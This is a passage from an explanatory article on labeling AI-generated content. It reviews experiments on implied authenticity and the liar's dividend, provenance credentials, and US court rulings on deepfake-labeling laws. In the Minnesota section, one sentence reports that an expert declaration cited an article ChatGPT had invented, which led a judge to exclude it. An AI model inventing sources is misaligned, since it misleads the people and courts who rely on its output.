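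The table also assumes that labels are missing at random, which makes them look more useful than they are. Suppose that 5 of the 20 AI images are meant to deceive, and that their makers remove the marks while everyone else complies. The platform labels the 15 harmless ones. Of the 85 unlabeled images, 5 are deceptive, or 5.9%, compared with 5% of the whole feed. An unlabeled image is now slightly more likely to be deceptive than it was before labeling began, but viewers may trust it more.

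Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured that inclination among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025, more than a year before the EU's labeling rules applied. Each participant saw six posts with AI images and six with genuine photographs, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled images by 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations, whether the wording was "AI-generated" or "Misleading", and raised that of unlabeled images by 0.057, about a fifth as much.

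That gain is under two points on a 100-point scale, and some increase was justified because only 3 of the 9 unlabeled images in the labeled groups were AI-made, compared with 6 of 12 in the group without labels. Participants did not know these numbers, but they hardly overreacted. The gain was statistically significant only for genuine photographs, which people should trust more, although the experiment was too small to establish that AI images gained less. Pawelczyk and colleagues reasonably warn that even a small increase could do harm because there are so many unlabeled fakes online.

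For headlines, Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabeled items in either experiment, even though they told participants in the second that every AI headline would be labeled. The evidence is so far weaker than the arithmetic might suggest, and it could change as labels spread. The literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only if participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. People interpret a label in light of the content around it, and a labeling law would change how much of that content is labeled.

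### The liar's dividend

Fakes also give people an excuse to deny real recordings. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. They argue that as the public learns more about deepfakes, people caught on camera can more plausibly claim that the footage is fake, so teaching people to be suspicious can help liars.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of real scandals, and some then read a false denial from the politician involved. When the scandal was reported in writing, the denial raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than an apology or silence. It largely failed when participants saw the scandal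 on video. The false denials did not lower general trust in the media, and a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

The finding that "deepfake" claims are weak against video is reassuring but dated. Schiff and colleagues reported it in 2023, before the public could make realistic video with tools such as Sora. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* (2024), by the same researchers, describes it as the current state of affairs. Now that such tools are available, a denial that once sounded absurd may seem reasonable.

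Politicians have noticed that they could dismiss real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The episode does not show that such denials work.

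Labels offer limited protection against people who dismiss real recordings as fake. If nearly every fake carried a label, an unlabeled recording would be hard to dismiss. But as long as anyone can remove a label, a person incriminated by a real recording can say that a forger made it and removed the label.

A deepfake warning mistakenly put on a real video can help the person it incriminates. When Clark and Lewandowsky put one on a real video of the official's confession, the share of viewers who judged him guilty based on the video fell from 90% to 66%. The share fell only from 83% to 79% for a video of a vegan influencer admitting that she had eaten meat, and the difference in average ratings was not significant. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also made viewers of the official's real video less sure of his guilt, but it did not convince them that the video was fake. China's "suspected"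 labels carry the same risk when they appear on real recordings.

### Authenticating genuine recordings instead

Some people would therefore label real content instead. A camera that digitally signs its pictures gives an honest photographer evidence when a politician calls them fake. This approach also doesn't rely on forgers, who will never label their own work reliably.

Evidence that labeling authentic content helps viewers is encouraging but limited. In experiments that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in 2020, warnings on some news headlines led people to place undeserved trust in unlabeled ones, and adding "Verified" labels to true headlines removed that effect. But those labels meant that fact-checkers had confirmed the story, whereas a camera's signature confirms only where a file came from. A signed photograph can still have a false caption or show a screen playing a fake.

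In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested provenance records with 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records often led participants to doubt deceptive images, particularly when they showed that an image was a composite. But some participants also disbelieved honest images when the record was incomplete or invalid. This is a serious drawback because social networks still routinely damage or discard the records.

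Authentication can have the opposite effect to implied authenticity, casting doubt on honest people whose images lack credentials. In the same feed of 80 genuine and 20 AI-made images, if a quarter of the genuine ones carry credentials, 80 images have none, and 20 of those (25%) are AI-made. If 90% of the genuine ones carry credentials, only 28 images have none, and 20 of those (71%) are AI-made. So as more people adopt credentials, it becomes more reasonable to disbelieve someone without them, such as a witness who films a police shooting on an old phone.

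A photographer may have good reason not to want a provenance record attached to her pictures. The C2PA standard does not require the record to name her, but a time, a place and a device can be enough for a government to find her. The human rights group WITNESS has argued that such systems should record how a file was made, not who made it. If she removes the record to protect herself, viewers cannot tell from its absence whether the picture is real or forged.

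Credentials are safest to rely on where someone can also examine other evidence. A newspaper's picture desk or a court can use a valid signature to rebut a claim that a picture is fake. If the picture has no signature, they can question witnesses or compare other footage. People scrolling through a feed won't make these checks, so platforms that display credentials should avoid presenting a missing one as a warning. California's rule for cameras and phones, due in 2028, will put many more signed pictures into circulation, but how platforms present unsigned ones will matter at least as much as the signatures.

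## May a government compel the label?

In the United States, a law requiring a label can be unconstitutional even if the label is accurate and helpful. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and a law that makes someone add "made with AI" to a video compels speech. How strong a justification the government needs depends mainly on whether the speech is political or commercial.

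Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate political speech, and few laws pass. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Requiring only true statements does little to save a law. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charities.

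Courts apply a looser test to advertising, set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. An AI label on a wholly generated picture should qualify as factual. A "Made with AI" label on a retouched photograph might not, and photographers have complained to Meta about such labels.

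### The Harris parody and California's law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a spoof campaign ad in which an AI-generated voice of Vice President Kamala Harris said things she had never said. He labeled it "PARODY" and added a notice about digitally generated sounds or visuals. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to Musk's post, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839. Kohls sued the same day.

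AB 2839 prohibited realistic, digitally made or altered media that showed candidates doing or saying things they hadn't, if the content was reasonably likely to harm the candidates' reputations or electoral prospects. Almost anyone who received such content could sue. Satirists could publish it if they added a notice, but the notice had to be at least as large as the largest text in the video and stay on screen throughout.

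That size rule is harsher than it sounds because the required notice is long. "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" has 64 characters, including spaces. If a video's largest caption fits 16 characters across the screen, the notice needs four full lines in letters of the same size, which would cover most of a widescreen picture.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of the law in October 2024 and issued a final ruling against it in August 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he agreed with the state that protecting elections is a compelling interest, and cited the robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he found that the law discriminated in three ways. It singled out speech about elections, treated broadcasters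 and candidates more leniently than other speakers, and penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one.

He also thought California had less restrictive options, such as relying on defamation law, limiting the ban to lies about when and where to vote, or paying for public education and fact-checking. He found the law too vague as well. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video would violate it, the lawyer took no position.

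Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". That is too broad, because Kohls had put a disclaimer on this joke himself and users still reposted it more than 240,000 times. Mendez's narrower finding, that a notice of the required size would drown out the message, is much stronger. California offered to drop the size rule, but Mendez refused to save the law that way. Without that rule, the law would still have required labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive, which makes little sense. His injunction protects only the named plaintiffs.

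Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, on different grounds. It required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. Congress could amend Section 230 by ordinary legislation, which cannot change the First Amendment. Until it does, platforms could try the same argument against other state laws that require them to label users' posts.

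### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 was also a ban with an exception for labeled content. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, challenged it. O'Brien wanted to post AI-generated pictures of the governor holding signs, one of which would read "Satire and parody require labels". The law required a notice as large as the biggest text in the image, plus a citation to the source of any picture she had altered.

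In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the law on much the same grounds as in California (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The state's expert had conceded that better media literacy would help people recognize political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Judge Shanlyn Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech to save money.

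Both judges were more confident in fact-checking and education than the experiments justify. The fake confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's study kept influencing viewers who accepted that it was fake, and a fact-check would have the same problem as a label. But under strict scrutiny the state must prove that the alternatives would fail, so uncertain evidence counts against the law.

Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices began investigating, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. In September 2026 a federal judge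 barred the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer while their case continues, but the law still applies to everyone else in Montana.

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake close to an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to influence the result. The law has no express exception for labeled deepfakes. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabeled post. It has survived so far because courts haven't ruled on its merits.

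In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court held that Kohls had no standing, meaning that the law did not threaten him enough to let him sue, because it covers only deepfakes realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and a video labeled as parody isn't. Franson did have standing, but the court turned her down because she had waited sixteen months to challenge a law she had voted for.

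One of the state's two experts in the case, who argued that free speech could not counter deepfakes well enough, submitted a declaration citing an article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded the declaration, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls and Franson.

X Corp. brought its own suit, *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In December 2025 a judge threw out its Section 230 claim for lack of standing but left the First Amendment claim undecided, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint, again arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution.

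### Would a pure disclosure rule do better?

These states banned certain content, though Hawaii and California exempted content that carried a label. A pure disclosure rule only requires publishers to say that they used AI. Its defenders can cite *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a requirement that political ads identify their sponsor. The Court reasoned that disclosure doesn't prevent anyone from speaking. Newsom's office likewise defended California's measures as "commonsense labeling requirements".

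For a satirist, a ban on publishing without a label can differ little from a requirement to add one, since under either rule she must label what she publishes. Mendez rejected the comparison with campaign finance and wrote that even transparency laws face strict scrutiny if they compel noncommercial speech.

The distinction matters more for candidates and political committees, which already have to put their names on their ads. A separate California law requiring them to disclose substantial use of AI remained in force after the 2024 injunction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). A law requiring a short notice on ads by registered committees, with no test of whether the ad harms anyone, probably has the best chance of surviving in court, though it would not have applied to Kohls.

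In August 2026 The Babylon Bee asked a federal court to block the "government-scripted" disclaimer that New Mexico requires on deceptive political advertisements (*Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum*, 2026).

### Federal agencies and the platforms' own rules

In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed a rule that would have required only disclosure. Television and radio stations would have had to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, announce it on air and note it in their public files. The proposal did not cover online ads. Brendan Carr, one of two commissioners who voted against it, argued that voters would see a warning on a television ad but not on the same ad online. The FCC had not adopted the rule when Carr became its chairman in January 2025, which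 made adoption unlikely.

In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write a rule that the advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned for. It said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent, so it would miss most deepfakes by outsiders.

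Google and Meta have stricter policies than either agency. Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content since November 2023, and Meta introduced a similar rule for political and social-issue ads in January 2024. Both exempt minor edits such as cropping and color correction. The First Amendment restrains governments rather than companies, so Google and Meta can require labels that a state could not. They can also drop these policies at any time, and they rely heavily on advertisers to disclose their use of AI.

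The White House once encouraged the marking of AI-generated content but now resists state mandates. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking and content authentication, partly so that people could recognize genuine government communications. The order did not require private companies to mark their output. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

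In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws deemed "onerous" and directed agencies to withhold funding from states that regulate AI, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The administration is therefore open to some disclosure rules but prefers one federal standard to many state ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court, Congress or an agency with the necessary authority to override it. States have kept legislating in the meantime.

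### Synthetic performers in advertisements

New York's governor signed a labeling law for advertisements in the same month as Trump's order. Since 9 June 2026, ads there must "conspicuously disclose" AI-generated people who stand in for actors. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Huamani's *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). The law exempts audio ads, ads that use AI only for translation, and ads for films or games that themselves feature synthetic performers. California followed in September with a law that also covers voices, as MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reported.

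The advertising industry opposed both laws. The American Association of Advertising Agencies complained that New York was "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process", and the industry said that California's law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". There is real uncertainty in some cases, such as when an ad combines a software-generated face with a real actor's filmed body. The burden seems small, since a line of small text would usually be enough. Advertisers' main fear may be that customers will like an ad less once they know it uses AI, as the TikTok and Instagram studies suggest they would. That fear carries little weight under *Zauderer*, in which the Supreme Court described an advertiser's interest in withholding factual information as minimal.

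The industry has a better argument, which is that the laws are meant to protect workers rather than to prevent deception about products. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, backed both laws, and Newsom presented California's as protecting workers. A shopper who mistakes an AI-generated model for a real person hasn't necessarily been misled about the shampoo. If *Zauderer* covered only deception about the product, courts might strike down the laws. But the federal appeals courts for New York and California have both accepted other legitimate interests, so advertisers would probably lose.

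Disclosure rules outside advertising raise similar questions for AI developers. A California law requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and Musk's company xAI challenged it in court on First Amendment and other grounds. The district court refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. If California loses the appeal, AI transparency laws well beyond those on training data could also be at risk.

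### The civil-liberties objections

Civil-liberties groups had doubts about deepfake laws long before these rulings. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published a post titled *We Don't Need New Laws for Faked Videos, We Already Have Them*, which pointed to laws such as those against defamation, fraud and extortion. The judges in California and Hawaii later reasoned in much the same way. Defenders of labels can fairly reply that a defamation suit takes years and would end long after the election, while a label reaches voters before they vote.

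The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objects to mandatory AI disclaimers as compelled speech. The Liberty Justice Center's *Kohls v. Ellison* warns that satirists could face prosecution "simply because their speech was generated or enhanced using new technology". The usual answer is an exemption for satire, such as the EU's lighter rule for evidently satirical works, but such exemptions protect broad comedy better than deadpan. Readers have mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, and fact-checkers have examined them, so a satirist who imitates her target well may lose an exemption that depends on whether people could be fooled.

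Labeling laws can also cover ordinary editing. Hawaii's definition covered content made with any "digital technology", which includes a photograph edited by hand in a 1990s program. Lawmakers can exempt routine edits, as India and the EU do, or confine the law to content that is likely to hurt a candidate. But a harm test invites selective enforcement. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Park observed that nobody will sue over a deepfake that helps them, and she feared that officials would judge the risk of harm according to their own biases. A rule based only on how content was made gives officials less discretion, but it applies to far more harmless speech. No wording removes this trade-off entirely, though requiring only a small label makes the broader rule easier to defend.

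The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is also skeptical of provenance systems, arguing in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm Than Good* (2024) that authentication schemes would favor people with approved devices and software from large companies. Supporters can answer that nobody has to use such a device, but that reply weakens as viewers learn to distrust unsigned pictures.

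Machine-readable marks raise a more serious worry about anonymity than visible labels do, because a hidden code can identify a person and the words "AI-generated" don't. In 2005, EFF decoded the patterns of tiny yellow dots that some color laser printers were adding to every page, and found that they recorded the date, time and printer's serial number. American law strongly protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. A system for tracing anonymous sources, which Pope Francis asked about, can expose dissidents as well as propagandists.

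The objection holds in China, where the labeling rules require hidden references and logs, and separate rules require online services to verify users' identities. Together, these let the authorities trace a picture to a person. California also requires a unique identifier in the hidden mark, but its law forbids the public detection tool to reveal personal provenance data. To identify a user, an investigator would still need the company's account records. The danger to anonymity comes mostly from those records and from identity checks, so a government can require marks without creating that danger if it also limits what data companies store and who can get it.

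India's rules threaten speech less directly, by exposing platforms to liability for what users post. In September 2024, in a case brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra, the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment to the same IT Rules that had put similar pressure on platforms. That amendment had let a government unit flag posts about the government's business as fake, and platforms that left them up risked their legal immunity. The labeling rules are easier to defend because they depend on how a video was made, not on whether its criticism of the government is true. But a platform that risks its immunity over a missing label has the same reason to take down a satirical video when in doubt.
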